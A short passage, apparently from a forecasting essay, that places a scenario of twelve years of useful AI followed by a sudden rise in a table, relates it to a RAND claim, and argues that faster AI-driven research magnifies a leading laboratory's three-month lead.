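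History A, with twelve years of useful AI followed by a sudden rise, belongs in the top right of the table. The RAND claim fits this history best if people adopt AI reasonably quickly, because the world changes before AGI and AI still advances rapidly afterwards. The earlier change would give governments years of evidence that AI matters, but it would do little to reduce the leading laboratory's advantage, because once research is going ten times faster, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace.
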